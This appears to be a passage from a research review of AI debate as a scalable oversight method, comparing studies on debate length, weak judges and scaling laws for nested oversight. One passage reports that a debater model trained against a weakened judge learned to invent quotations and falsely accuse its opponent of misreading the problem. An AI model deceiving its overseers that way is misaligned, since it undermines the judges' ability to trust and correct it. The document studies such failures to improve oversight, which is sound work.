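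| Correct answers | After the arguments | After the counter-arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Quotations only | 74.8% | 74.8% |
| Quotations and arguments | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| Quotations only, abstaining encouraged | 63.3% | 66.7% |
| Quotations and arguments, abstaining encouraged | 60.6% | 64.7% |

Compared with the control, the counter-arguments lowered the share of correct answers by 0.6 points in one version and raised it by 0.7 in the other. Anyone extrapolating from these results would have predicted that a third round would have no effect. The later success involved changes to much more than length, so it may not refute that prediction.

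| | Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Michael and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What judges could read | The whole story, for up to five minutes | Only what the debaters quoted |
| Comparison | Quotations without arguments | A consultant who was wrong half the time |
| Questions from the judge | No | Yes, between rounds |
| Who argued | Hired writers, answering arguments written earlier | Mostly competitive debaters, answering each other |
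| Length | Fixed | The judge decided, 2.7 rounds on average |

The difference in length is the smallest of these, with successful debates less than one round longer on average. In the same study, debates between copies of GPT-4 lasted longer still, at 3.8 rounds, and were no better than consultancy (78% against 80%). More rounds help little if debaters repeat the same quotations, and 35% of the material the AI debaters quoted was already in the debate, compared with 3% for people.

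The change of comparison may matter most, because consultancy is much easier to beat than a judge reading the story alone. The same debates could show a 10-point advantage over consultancy and no advantage over quotations.

Michael and colleagues list several of these differences and suggest that leaving the number of rounds open could help a debate even if it ends early. If the judge can always ask for another round, a debater who lies has to expect a reply, which would make even the opening statements more honest. Stopping an open-ended debate after two rounds would then give better results than running a debate with a fixed limit of two.

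Their analysis of wrong verdicts is weaker evidence for longer debates than it first appears. The judge had stopped after one round in 25% of the mistakes, but that is only six of about 24 debates. The analysis also doesn't cover how often judges who stopped that early were right.

In a later study by Carro and colleagues, human judges became more accurate over a fixed three rounds of debate, without a hidden text and without questioning the debaters. So neither feature is necessary for debate to help people. But these judges started from their own, often mistaken, beliefs and had no evidence to read before the debate, so their improvement could have come from the information in the opening statements as easily as from the rebuttals.

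To isolate the effect of length, an evaluator would keep the open-ended set-up, randomly assign each debate a limit of one, two, four or eight rounds, and tell everyone the limit. The evaluator would give a second group no announced limit and stop each debate at random after one, two, four or eight rounds. Comparing the two groups would show how much expecting another reply affects the results.

### Whether weak judges gain or lose from more rounds

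The conflict over weak judges matters more for oversight because debate is meant for such judges. Three of the studies described earlier have conflicting results.

| | Khan and colleagues | Elasky and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Best of 16 candidates | Untrained | Trained to win |
| Text hidden from the judge | Yes | No | No |
| Assigned answers | Yes | No | No |
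| Longest exchange | 6 rounds | A solution, then 2 rounds | 3 turns |
| Extra turns and weak judges | Harm after round 2 | Little effect | Help |

The studies may not conflict, because they may differ only in the number of rounds they cover. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the rebuttal that helped was the third turn, while the decline that Khan and colleagues found began only after four turns. A judge whose accuracy rises until round two and falls afterwards could produce both results. This explanation requires the fewest assumptions, but if it is correct, extrapolating from the early rounds would wrongly forecast that accuracy rises in later ones.

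Hiding the story from the judges should have favoured longer debates, since each round can reveal more of it. The weak judges still got worse as debates grew longer, so the hidden text can't explain their decline unless it hurt them in some other way, such as by preventing them from checking the debaters' claims. Seeing the full task doesn't guarantee that judges benefit from longer debates either, because Elasky and colleagues' judges could see everything and gained nothing from rebuttals.

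**Assigned answers.** When the experimenter assigns the answers, every extra round gives another speech to a debater defending a wrong one. A proposer that chooses its own answer usually defends a right one in its rebuttal, at least on problems it can mostly solve, which could explain why the rebuttal helped in training. But having a last speaker who is usually correct is probably not enough, because rebuttals didn't help in Elasky and colleagues' study, where the proposers also chose their own answers and the debater models solved 60% to 74% of the problems alone.

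**Training** is the clearest difference between the two studies with visible tasks. When trained against the weakened judge, the critic learned to make up quotations and falsely claim that the proposer had misread the problem. A rebuttal lets the proposer correct such claims, but untrained critics haven't learned these tricks, so there may be little to correct. Training can't be the whole explanation, though, because the rebuttal didn't help with the standard judge, whose verdicts had already held up without it.

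"Weak" also covers different problems. GPT-3.5-Turbo was a less capable model reading long transcripts, while Kenton and colleagues took a newer model and stopped it from reasoning before it answered. A model that loses track of long arguments should do worse with every round, but one that can't work through the problem itself may benefit from having another model do it. In the hate speech system, a pair of weak advocates with a strong judge did much better than a pair of strong advocates with a weak judge, which suggests that good arguments don't help a judge who can't use them.

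The most plausible explanation is that a rebuttal helps when the critic has learned to mislead a judge who can still follow the reply, but that a weak judge eventually loses track as the rounds continue. To test this, an evaluator could extend the three-turn exchange with the weakened judge to six rounds, using debaters trained for that length. If accuracy falls after round two, the number of rounds is enough to explain why the studies disagree. If accuracy keeps rising, the evaluator should repeat the experiment with assigned answers, then with a hidden text, changing one feature at a time. Also running each version with untrained debaters would show whether rebuttals become more useful as the critic learns to mislead.

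### Forecasting over ability instead of depth

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) makes related forecasts about how oversight changes as the overseen model becomes more capable than its overseer. All its debates have three rounds, so the results can't show what happens as debates get longer, but the method is useful.

The researchers measured ability with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player with a 400-point lead wins about 91% of the time. Each model got a general rating, taken from a public ranking of chatbots, and separate ratings as a judge and as a debater. The researchers then fitted a curve with up to three parts: flat while a model is too weak to play, rising as it improves, and flat again once it plays as well as the game allows.

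On TruthfulQA, judges improved with general ability while debaters stayed about the same. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the curves were mostly flat for both judges and debaters. The slope on one task therefore didn't predict the slope on the other. Similarly, the best number of rounds differed between the hate speech datasets.

From these curves, Engels and colleagues calculated how well a chain of overseers would work, in which a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises an even stronger one. The chance that the whole chain works is the product of the chances at each step. For a total gap of 400 points, debate had a 51.7% chance of success, compared with 9.4% to 13.5% for the other three games they studied. Debate's higher figure is still barely better than chance, because a judge who guesses is right in half of all debates, whereas a random player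 almost never wins the other games.

Each step in such a chain is a separate game rather than another round of one debate. Multiplying the steps' success rates assumes that the steps are independent, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real steps may make each other's errors worse or better. That assumption would be even less safe for rounds of a debate, since each round responds to the last.

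Their calculation also assumes that the curve keeps rising, even though the fitted curve allows for a plateau. They chose between curves of different complexity using the *Akaike information criterion*, which rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. This reduces the risk of fitting noise, but no such criterion can detect a plateau beyond the data. In the jailbreak series, a straight line fits rounds one to three closely but doesn't predict what happens afterward.

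### The missing test over depth

No published study appears to have used early rounds to forecast results in later rounds and then tested the forecast on new questions. Researchers make informal forecasts whenever they use a pilot to set the number of rounds, as in *When Order Matters*, but they don't test them.

Adding a round to an existing experiment isn't a sufficient test either if something else changes at the same time. In the four-round debates by Prasad and Nguyen, the set of models also changed.

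Even a method with a good record of forecasting long debates from short ones could miss some late changes, because the early verdicts may show no sign of them. In the prime-counting debate, a weak judge might be close to guessing until the round that isolates a single number, so a flat accuracy curve over three rounds would not predict its later success. If a critic is trained to save its attack for the final speech, the early rounds could instead give no warning of a late failure. Obfuscated arguments may also appear only when a debate is long enough for the debaters to build them.

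The evaluator should therefore run at least some debates at the full intended depth, even if the forecast looks good. About 160 questions give an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point fall in accuracy if 20% of the verdicts change, according to the formula for McNemar's test given earlier. That is too few to measure a small decline, but enough to detect a collapse that a curve fitted to three rounds could not predict.
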